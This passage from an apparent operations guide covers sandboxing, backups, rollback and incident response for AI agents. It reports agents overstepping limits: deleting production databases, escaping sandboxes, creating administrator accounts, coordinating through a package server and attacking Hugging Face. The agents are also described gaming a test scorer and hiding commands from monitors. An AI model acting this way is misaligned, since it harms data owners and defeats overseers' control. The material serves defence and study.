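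It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

These cases show why a team can't judge a sandbox by its incident record. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of passing without an incident, even with the connection open. An ordinary coding agent, which isn't told to attack anything, would probably take even longer to reveal the fault.

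### Which of the new practices suit an ordinary company

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before they run. It also asked outside organisations to adopt a set of practices when they test its pre-release models with reduced security safeguards. Customers who use its normal products don't have to follow these practices, but most of the practices are useful for them too.

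| Practice for evaluators | Version for the shop's coding agent |
|---|---|
| Allow no internet access by default, except to the model's API, and keep the API key outside | Do the same, but also allow the package mirror |
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | Run a short automatic check at the start of each session |
| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision | Leave this to the sandbox's supplier and install its updates quickly |
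| Confirm that the task is solvable | Confirm that the project builds and its test services respond before an unattended run |
| State the scope as an instruction | Put the permitted folders and services in the instruction file |
| Monitor each run live and stop it if it leaves its scope | Stop unattended runs after repeated blocked connections and alert someone |

The session check is probably the most valuable of these. A script can try to open an outside website, write a file in the home folder and read a dummy credential, all of which should fail. Like the test of the production credentials, it should also include one action that succeeds, such as writing a file in the project folder. The agent has to run the script, because commands that a developer types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

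Agents often look for another route when the intended one is blocked, so evaluators confirm that a task is solvable. The PocketOS deletion started this way, after credentials didn't match. Anthropic later built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict real behaviour, but the results suggest that stating the scope is not enough to confine an agent when a task has no permitted solution.

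Anthropic recommends stating a model's scope as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a connection is open by mistake, the second statement is false, and the model may conclude that the websites it can reach aren't real. The instruction not to access the internet still applies in that case.

Full live monitoring is harder for a small company because it uses a second model or a set of rules to check the agent's reasoning, actions and traffic. The agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Monitors that Anthropic tested by having them read the models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged from that text that the environment was a simulation. Blocked connections are a simpler signal that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

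### Approval prompts compared with sandboxing

Many coding agents ask the developer to approve commands before they run, which would be a strong control if developers examined every request. The available figures suggest that developers commonly approve requests without reading them, though nobody appears to have measured directly how often this happens.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently more willing to object to an overall approach than to a single command. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with the permission prompts switched off.

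Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the normal prompts. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful in an artificial environment than they would be with their own files, but the decline is what one would expect if people stop paying attention.

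The same study tested auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. The classifier is also a model itself, and in a separate test with deliberately hostile examples, it missed 7% even after improvements.

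A sandbox blocks every deletion outside the work folder, so it doesn't have to recognise which commands are dangerous. Commands confined to that folder can do less harm, which makes many permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session with 60 prompts would have about 10, and the developer might read those more carefully.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure access for each new capability. A developer who keeps running into blocked connections may switch the sandbox off. The shop can reduce this problem by keeping one tested configuration for each project where agents can't edit it, and by responding quickly when a developer needs another service.

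Approval prompts remain useful for actions that sandbox rules can't fully control. A sandbox may allow the agent to contact the code host, but it can't detect whether a particular upload contains something confidential. OpenAI's lower-risk setting for Codex combines the two methods by letting the agent work freely inside the sandbox and asking for approval when it needs to act outside it. The shop can do something similar, using a classifier to screen the requests and having a person decide on any that would be difficult or impossible to undo.

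## Keeping backups and reversing an agent's actions

Sandboxes and approval prompts prevent many harmful actions, but an agent can still do damage with permissions it needs for its work. The team then has to restore an earlier copy of the data or reverse what the agent did. Restoring a copy works well after an agent deletes a database. Reversal is better when an agent has made ten wrong changes while customers placed a thousand valid orders, because restoring a copy would also erase the orders.

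### Recovery point and recovery time

A backup plan starts with two targets. The *recovery point* is how much recent data a restore may lose, and the *recovery time* is how long the restore may take.

If the shop copies its database once a night, a deletion can destroy up to 24 hours of order records. At $20,000 of sales a day, the shop could be unable to identify up to $20,000 of paid orders, or $10,000 on average if the deletion comes at a random time. Hourly copies reduce these figures to about $833 and $417. A six-hour restore also costs $5,000 in missed sales, however recent the copy is.

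Recovery time starts when the data disappears, so it includes the time spent noticing the loss, finding a copy and reaching someone who can restore it. At PocketOS, the restore took 30 minutes but came two days after the deletion.

The replica behind the shop's read-only view doesn't count as a backup, because it would repeat a deletion within seconds.

### Copies that an agent can't delete

The shop keeps its backups in a separate hosting account with its own logins. A program in that account fetches each backup from the live account, so nothing in the live account needs permission to write or delete backups. An agent can't reach the backups even if it finds every credential in the live account.

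Each copy is also locked until a set date, so even the backup account's administrator can't change or delete it. This protects the copies if someone steals the administrator's login, but the shop can't remove a copy it made by mistake and must pay to store it until the date passes. Locked copies also keep the details of customers who have since asked the shop to erase their data, so the shop keeps a list of erasure requests outside the database and repeats the erasures after any restore.

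Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, is a weaker protection that suits data still in use.

If the shop encrypts its backups, it needs a copy of the key outside the live account. Otherwise, an agent that deletes the key makes every backup unreadable, even if the backup files are intact.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). That evening, the agent deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a separate course platform he also ran. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes each step.

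To save perhaps $5–10 a month, Grigorev had added the new website to the Terraform setup that managed the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. Terraform lists the servers and databases it manages in a *state file*. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so on the new one Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

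While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as a simpler way to clean up. Grigorev thought this made sense, because Terraform had created the duplicates, and let the command run.

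The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic snapshots that Grigorev was relying on as backups. The latest snapshot was from 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion.

To get a faster response, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account, and the platform was online again after about a day. As with PocketOS, only the hosting company could restore the surviving copy, and the customer hadn't known about it.

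Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* puts more weight on the agent's wide permissions. The missing state file explains why the cleanup started, but such mistakes are hard to prevent. The agent's permissions and the shared setup allowed one command to delete another project's database and its backups.

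Grigorev has since added several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Effect if the accident happened again | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Backups that Terraform doesn't manage | `terraform destroy` would leave them in place | A credential for the whole account might still delete them |
| Earlier versions of each stored backup file | He could recover a deleted file | Someone with enough permission can delete the versions too |
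| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | The command would fail | Someone with enough permission can switch the protection off |
| State file in shared storage | Every computer would use the same record | The file still lists everything that one command can destroy |
| No commands run by agents | Grigorev would review the plan and run it himself | He could overlook a deletion |

These measures would very probably prevent the same accident. They are weaker against a compromised agent with an administrator's credential, because they include neither a separate account for backups nor an immutable copy.

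### Testing that a backup works

Grigorev also automated a daily restore test. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m. An hour later, a program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program tests the new database by counting the rows in one table, then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. The system then deletes the previous day's copy. If the live database fails, Grigorev has a recent replacement ready to start.

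Frequent tests matter because a backup job can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the shop's job breaks about once every two years. If the shop tests a restore every six months, a fault goes unnoticed for three months on average, so the shop has no working backup job for roughly an eighth of the time. With a daily test, that share falls to less than 0.1%.

Counting rows shows that the database opens, but a table with missing or false rows could also pass this test. The shop should compare the number of orders with the live count at the time of the backup, check the time of the newest order, and compare total payments with the payment service's records. The test program also needs permission to delete old test databases, so the shop can run it in a third account that can read the backups but contains nothing important that the program could delete.

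Twice a year, the shop should rebuild the whole application in an empty account, using only the backups and the written instructions. If the recovery target is four hours and the rehearsal takes nine, the shop has to change the target or the method.

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027. The production company, Mastiff, had lost the edited episodes and couldn't restore them because a backup had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a claim, made by anonymous sources to the newspaper Aftonbladet, that an AI agent with access to Mastiff's server had deleted the season.

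Nobody has confirmed the agent's role. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that no AI agent had acted independently and that the main problem was the backup. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, her remarks did not entirely rule out AI involvement. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* (in Russian) reports that TV4 later announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff responsible, not AI. The case is therefore useful evidence about backups but not about agents.

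TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again. But keeping the originals isn't enough if the business can't wait for the finished work to be rebuilt.

### What to copy besides the database

For several parts of an AI-integrated application, an organization has the same choice between copying the finished result and rebuilding it. It can't copy or rebuild some other parts.

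| Part | What the shop keeps | What a restore involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, settings and tool lists | A copy of the repository outside the code host | Loading the numbered release that was live |
| Hosted model | Its dated name, the test messages and its past answers | Requesting the same version, or testing a replacement if the supplier has retired it |
| Fine-tuned weights | The weights, their hash, the training data and the training settings | Loading the file; retraining may give a model that behaves differently |
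| Search index | The documents, the index, and the name and version of the model that built it | Loading the index or rebuilding it |
| Agent memory | Each entry with its time and source | Removing false entries and anything derived from them |
| Infrastructure | The definitions and every recent version of the state file | Recreating servers, then checking that the state file matches them |

A search index for an AI component usually stores each passage as a list of numbers that a model has computed from the text. Another model would produce different numbers, so the shop can't search an old index with a new model. If the index holds 600,000 passages and the model processes 50 a second, a rebuild takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the shop has to recover within four hours, that leaves only 40 minutes for other work or delays, so it should back up the finished index too.

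*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts user preferences, open tasks, permissions, credentials and the conditions that make an agent act without a request as part of its memory, along with past conversations. The paper also points out that deleting an entry may leave its content in a summary that the agent wrote earlier. Suppose a customer persuades the shop's assistant to remember that she always gets free returns, and the assistant includes this in a summary of her account. Deleting the original entry doesn't correct the summary. If each entry records its sources, ordinary code can find both the original entry and the summary.

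The parts also have to match. If the shop restores Tuesday's database but keeps Thursday's agent memory, the memory may refer to refunds that aren't in the database. The shop therefore copies the parts at the same time and restores them together.

### False entries that are older than every backup

The daily restore test doesn't help if the live data was already wrong when the backup was made. Suppose the shop has grown to 1,000 orders an hour and keeps a backup from each of the last seven days. A faulty agent starts adding false entries to the order database, for example by marking some parcels as returned. The entries look normal, and staff don't discover them for ten days.

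By then, the oldest backup is from the third day after the false entries began, so all seven copies contain some of them. The shop needed to keep its backups for longer. Locking them wouldn't have helped, because the agent never touched them.

Even a clean copy from ten days earlier would lack every order since then:

10 days × 24 hours × 1,000 orders = 240,000 orders

The shop could restore that copy only if it had a separate record of those orders, such as a log of each customer's original request in an account the agent couldn't reach. Ordinary code could then replay the requests into the restored database. At 50 orders a second, this would take 80 minutes. The shop would have to disconnect the payment and email services during the replay, or it would charge 240,000 customers again.

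It may be better to keep the live database and correct only the false entries. If every change carries a release number, as the shop's refunds already do, the shop can list everything the faulty agent wrote. Suppose the list has 2,400 entries, one for every hundred orders. Staff can then use the old clean copy and the request log to help work out the right values. The shop also has to look for consequences, such as refunds that another component issued because a parcel seemed to have been returned.

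To have a clean copy, the shop must keep backups for at least as long as a problem might go unnoticed, plus the interval between copies. If a problem could go unnoticed for ten days and the shop makes daily copies, that is 11 days. The shop can cover a much longer period by keeping only one older copy per week. Seven daily and 12 weekly copies cover about 12 weeks with 19 copies, compared with 84 if all were daily. But the last clean copy may then be up to a week older than the first false entry, which adds as many as 168,000 orders to the replay.

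### Ways to undo single steps

Restoring a whole database is a slow way to fix one bad edit by a coding agent, so companies often need a more precise method. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Research on how to do so is scarce. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. The review doesn't cover the whole field, but its searches deliberately favoured topics such as rollback, so the choice of search topics probably doesn't explain the low number.

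There are four main methods:

| Method | What it can reverse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File log | Edits made with the agent's own editing tool | Files that a shell command changed |
| Shadow repository | Changes to files in the project folder | Databases, installed programs and files elsewhere |
| Full-machine snapshot | Files, programs and memory on one machine | Anything on another machine |
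| Compensating action | Some effects on outside services | Leaked data, and anything that has no opposite action |

A *file log* saves a copy of each file before the agent's editing tool changes it. It uses few resources and lets a developer undo one edit without losing the others.

A *shadow repository* is a second Git repository that records the state of the project without changing the developer's own version history. Cline, a coding assistant, saves the project to one by default after file changes and terminal commands. Another agent, Hermes, saves the project before it changes a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB and keeps at most 20 *checkpoints*, or saved states, per project. In the September case where Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,218 files, a shadow repository might have restored the test copy, but not the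 original files outside the project folder.

Restoring files without the conversation, or the conversation without the files, can cause new mistakes. Suppose an agent fixes a security hole and runs the tests, which pass. The developer then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation. The agent's prompt still includes the passing test results, so the agent may submit the insecure version. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Developers should normally restore both and rerun the tests on the code they plan to merge.

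A *full-machine snapshot* also captures running programs and the contents of memory. The sandbox service E2B briefly pauses the machine to take one and can later start any number of new machines from it.

### Whether full snapshots help an agent finish its work

Snapshots might also save work by letting a new agent continue from a failed agent's best point. Graviet and Shah (2026) tested this in *Returning to Development States* on five programming tasks, running each five times with a budget of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. In one arrangement, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the budget for three attempts from scratch. In the other, it made one attempt, and up to two new agents then continued from snapshots of that attempt.

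Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of the 25 runs, and continuing from snapshots succeeded in 6. The agents that continued from snapshots had the earlier agent's machine but not its understanding of the work, so they spent much of their budget working out what had happened. Some kept building on a wrong decision preserved in the snapshot. The first attempt had also used part of the budget, which left less for the others.

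The result was different when the agent's progress was stored in a database. Graviet and Shah built a task that required a database outside the project folder, then stopped an agent partway through. New agents that started from a full snapshot solved the task in 4 of 5 runs. Agents that started from the beginning never solved it, nor did agents that received only the changed code. In the one failure with a snapshot, the agent had the database but declared the task complete without making the last required change.

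Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the study. The main result is more credible because it is unfavourable to Daytona's product, but the researchers designed the database task to need a snapshot. The study tested one inexpensive model on only a few tasks, so the exact rates don't mean much. For ordinary code changes, the shop should probably discard a failed run and start again. Snapshots make more sense when an agent has spent hours setting up databases and services.

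### Saving the state before each command

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that treats each command like a database transaction, which either completes fully or has no effect. The sandbox runs harmless commands directly and blocks known destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. It restores the copy if the command reports an error and discards the copy if the command succeeds.

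In tests, the sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands and restored the folder after all 20 failures. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%, although Yan gives the slowdown as 14.5%. Most of the extra 1.8 seconds was spent copying a 250 MB folder, so larger projects would take longer unless the storage system can take faster snapshots.

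The more serious problem is that the sandbox reverses only commands that fail. The `terraform destroy` command at DataTalks.Club and the deletion at PocketOS both succeeded. If a command deleted the wrong folder without an error, the sandbox would discard the only copy. Only the list of blocked commands could prevent that.

The shop can keep the copies for a day instead of discarding them. A hundred full copies of a 250 MB folder take up 25 GB, but a storage system that saves only the differences needs much less. The copies have to be outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't delete them.

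### Why a restored agent may pay twice

None of these copies can reverse a payment. Suppose the shop's assistant issues a $40 refund, and the next step, which sends the receipt, crashes. The agent software restores the checkpoint from before the refund. The restored conversation has no record of the refund, so the assistant issues it again.

Payment services protect against repeated requests. Each request carries an ID, and if the same ID arrives twice, the service returns the first result without making a second payment. An ordinary program can save the ID and resend the same request. When an agent retries, however, its model writes the request again and may generate a new ID, in which case the service treats it as a new payment. Setting the model's sampling randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

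In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent repeated the transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. None of the 12 agent frameworks they examined guaranteed that a tool call would run only once. These trials used one model and are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that the restore caused the duplicates.

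The model's variability is only part of the cause. An ordinary program that generated a random ID after the checkpoint would also pay twice. The shop can therefore prevent most repeats by having ordinary code manage the IDs:

1. When a refund case opens, ordinary code creates one payment ID for that case.
2. Before each payment, the code writes the ID, order and amount to a log that a restore doesn't change.
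3. The code sends the request with that ID and adds the result to the log.
4. After a restore, the code checks the log first. If the log has a result, the agent receives that result and no new payment takes place. If the log has an ID but no result, the code asks the payment service what happened.

The ID should come from the case number, not the wording of the request, because the model may reword the request when it tries again. A customer who returns two items at different times needs a separate case for each, or the second refund will look like a repeat of the first.

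Many tools, including most email services, may not recognise repeated requests. For such tools, Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the record. If the two mean the same thing, the agent gets the earlier result. If they differ, for example in the recipient, the program blocks the request until someone confirms that it is a new action. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this, and the second model could wrongly match or distinguish requests, including those written to mislead it. The shop's ordinary code is more reliable for refunds.

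A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In the same experiments, a service that checked only an approval's signature accepted both attempts to reuse one, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Database restores carry a similar risk. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of single-use credentials that became valid again after a restore of Vault, a program for storing secrets. After restoring a backup, the shop should again cancel every credential it had cancelled since making that backup.

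### Compensating actions

When nobody can undo an action, the team may be able to offset it with a *compensating action*. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, ordinary code can shut the server down. If it orders 500 boxes instead of 50, the shop can cancel the order or return the rest. Some effect of the original action often remains, such as a charge for an hour's server rental or a restocking fee.

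For a task with several steps, the shop chooses a compensating action for each step in advance and applies these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. Suppose an agent reserves stock, charges a card and books a courier, and the courier then reports that it doesn't deliver to the address. The code refunds the card and then releases the stock. Ordinary code should run these actions instead of the agent, because an agent that made one mistake may make another while repairing it. Each compensating action also needs its own ID, so that a retry after a crash doesn't refund the customer twice.

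Some actions can't be fully undone. The shop can send a correction after a wrong email, but the customer has still read the first one. The same is true of actions that the shop's inventory marks as hard to undo, such as mistaken refunds and copied customer records.

Delaying such actions can work better than compensating for them. The shop limits automatic refunds to 25 an hour and $30 each, so a four-hour problem can cost $3,000. If each refund waits for an hour in a queue that the assistant can't control, staff can cancel the last 25, which reduces the loss to $2,250. With a four-hour wait, they can cancel nearly all the refunds. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice the delay. The same delay would be too long for a password-reset email, which the customer needs immediately.

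### When restoring the agent repeats the mistake

Even if an agent has changed nothing outside its sandbox, going back to an earlier checkpoint may not fix the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first important fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to information that several agents shared.

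Agents also struggled to recognise their mistakes. In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. When they did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, and no response completely removed the error.

Claude, a language model, made these judgements, and nobody measured how far human reviewers agreed with them. For 88 of the runs, the researchers could compare Claude's choice of starting point with an earlier human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, although they didn't measure quite the same thing. Most of the runs involved answering questions, and none changed an outside company's systems. The study therefore supports caution about restoring an agent after a bad plan, but it doesn't show how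 often payments or deletions would complicate a recovery.

Before restarting a restored agent, someone at the shop should find out what went wrong and correct the instructions or the plan. They may also need to go back further than they expect. In the runs with human labels, the median fault came 18% of the way through, which would be turn 9 in a run of 50 turns. If the agent changed files on every turn and the software kept only the last 20 checkpoints, as Hermes does by default, the oldest checkpoint would date from turn 31. The developer would have no checkpoint from before the mistake, just as the shop had no clean backup after ten days, and would have to start again from the last reviewed version of the code.

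## Detecting a compromised component and taking it out of service

Restoring data does little good while the component that damaged it is still running, so someone first has to notice the problem and stop the component. They can then work out what it did only if the organization was already keeping the right records.

### What to log

For each run of an agent, the shop keeps five kinds of record:

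| Record | Contents | What the shop can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's account, its release number, and who or what started the run | Which version acted, and for whom |
| Input | The full prompt, including retrieved documents and tool results | What could have steered it |
| Tool calls | The arguments, result and time of each call | What it changed |
| Credentials | An identifier for the credential behind each call, but not the secret itself | What to revoke |
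| Network traffic | The destination, time and size of each transfer, including blocked attempts | Where data may have gone |

Every record from a run carries the same run number. If a customer reports a strange refund, the run number in the payment record leads to the message that prompted the refund.

The agent must not be able to write to these records. The payment service, the tools and the network proxy each send their own entries to storage in a separate account. They use a login that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them.

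An agent's own transcript isn't enough to detect a compromise, because it may not show the commands the agent actually ran. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. The three researchers, from the AI testing organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, found successful substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, a network log kept outside the sandbox would show an upload even if the transcript showed a harmless command.

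The shop should keep raw data as well as summaries. When the same agents broke into Hugging Face, they encoded much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding key.

The logs also have to go back far enough. Agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's shared package server on 20 April 2026, and the alert that exposed the incident came 90 days later, on 19 July. If the shop's assistant handles 2,000 requests a day and each produces 100 KB of records, 90 days of logs take up only 18 GB. The logs contain customers' messages, so few people should be able to read them.

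### Alerts that don't depend on intent

It can take hours to decide whether an agent has gone wrong or is doing something unusual for a good reason, but some events justify an immediate response either way.

A *decoy credential* looks real but grants no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. No task requires it, so an alert has few innocent explanations. If a coding agent can find two real credentials and six decoys and picks one at random, it has a 75% chance of trying a decoy first. An agent that chooses by label is harder to catch, so the decoys need plausible names. Anyone who tests the separation between environments should know where the decoys are.

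Another useful alert goes off when a component contacts a destination for the first time. The shop needs this alert on its package mirror as well as on its agents. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server, which on 8 July contacted a public bug tracker, and there is little reason for a package server to do that. An alert for websites with a bad reputation would have been less useful, because the agents stored and relayed data through well-known public services.

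A burst of deletions, new accounts or refunds can also trigger an alert, but the threshold has to suit the time of day. If the assistant normally issues one refund an hour at night and refunds are independent, five in ten minutes would happen by chance in only about one ten-minute period in a million. In the shop's busiest hour, with 25 refunds, the same threshold would trigger an alert in about 40% of ten-minute periods. Real refunds aren't fully independent, since one faulty batch of products can produce many at once, so there will be some false alarms.

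The Cloud Security Alliance points out that a package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary, and that the breach shows only in the sequence. The shop can therefore add an alert for when all three occur in the same run. The security company Elastic argues that its existing detection rules watch for the types of behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but several of Hugging Face's own tools also produced signals during the attack, and nobody put them together in time.

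### The response, in order

Once an alert goes off, the shop takes six steps:

1. Stop the component and block new runs. If possible, pause its machine instead of deleting it, so that the contents of memory survive.
2. Revoke its credentials, including any it found or created, and test that each one no longer works.
3. Preserve the evidence by copying the logs, prompts, agent memory and a snapshot of the machine to locked storage.
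4. Find every effect outside the component, such as payments, emails, new accounts and files stored with other companies, and tell anyone affected.
5. Restore the damaged data and systems.
6. Re-admit the component under tighter limits.

The first two steps shouldn't wait for an explanation. The team has to collect evidence before restoring the component, because rebuilding a server can erase the only record of what happened on it. If stopping the component takes more than a minute or so, revoking its credentials first may be quicker.

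Anyone on duty, including support staff, may stop the assistant without approval, as may ordinary code. Restarting it requires the component's owner and a second person. Suppose a mistaken stop costs the shop $100 in staff time, while an hour's delay during a real attack costs $750. Stopping immediately is then cheaper than waiting an hour for approval whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 12%.

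### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to take these steps before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could download packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package server. OpenAI hosted the server internally, much as the shop runs its mirror.

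Agents had begun misusing Artifactory in training runs that spring. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note, and the server became a message board for agents that should have been working separately. By 26 May, agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the internet access around that time.

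On 26 June, agents created their own administrator accounts on Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their administrator access for another week.

By 4 July, the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a shared credential from new runs, blocked the known route to administrator access and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

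Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and rebuilt the message board that afternoon.

This response included a stop, revocation, preserved evidence and a rebuild, but it left out much of the search for outside effects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again in June. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. The preserved storage presumably contained the messages too, so reading them before the restart might have shown that agents had been getting onto the internet for weeks.

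### How Hugging Face detected the attack

On Saturday 11 July, agents began extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI believes the agents wanted the answers to their test, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in through a combination of signals, using a system in which a language model sorts real security alerts from noise. But noze, summarising Hugging Face's later report, explains that the system hadn't raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, and that the signals weren't connected while the attack was under way. The signals were evidently combined late. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on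 Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access and more than 57 hours after the first confirmed leak.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened its rules on what may run on its servers. Serious alerts now page someone within minutes every day, including weekends, when this attack spread.

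The investigators also needed an AI model to work through the evidence. The summary of Hugging Face's technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Many of these came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face had retrieved from an outside server the agents were using. The commercial models that the company tried first refused to analyse the attack commands because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. The shop should choose and test such a model before it needs one. Running the model internally also keeps stolen credentials out of a supplier's systems.

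### The alert of 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of a group of OpenAI's servers and created another administrator account. OpenAI's new rule for alerts about its models' behaviour calls for a pause if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule had applied to this alert, the deadline would have been 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

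In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely and removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran.

The same day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. That was a week after the attack had ended, so the search for outside effects should include asking other companies what they have seen.

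### Why ending the session isn't enough

Part of the damage on 19 July came from material that earlier agents had left behind. In a separate run, agents using a different model found a signing key in Artifactory's cache, along with code for forging credentials, and used them to give themselves administrator access. This did not require the earlier agents to still be running.

Revoking the earlier credentials wouldn't have been enough either, because anyone who has a signing key can make new credentials that the server accepts. Responders have to replace the key itself, so the shop needs a list of the keys used to issue credentials as well as the credentials in use.

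The agents had also stored material outside OpenAI, in two public Hugging Face repositories described in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. An outside security team catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510, including stolen files. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its models had broken into four accounts on four outside services. Deleting a sandbox does not affect these repositories or accounts.

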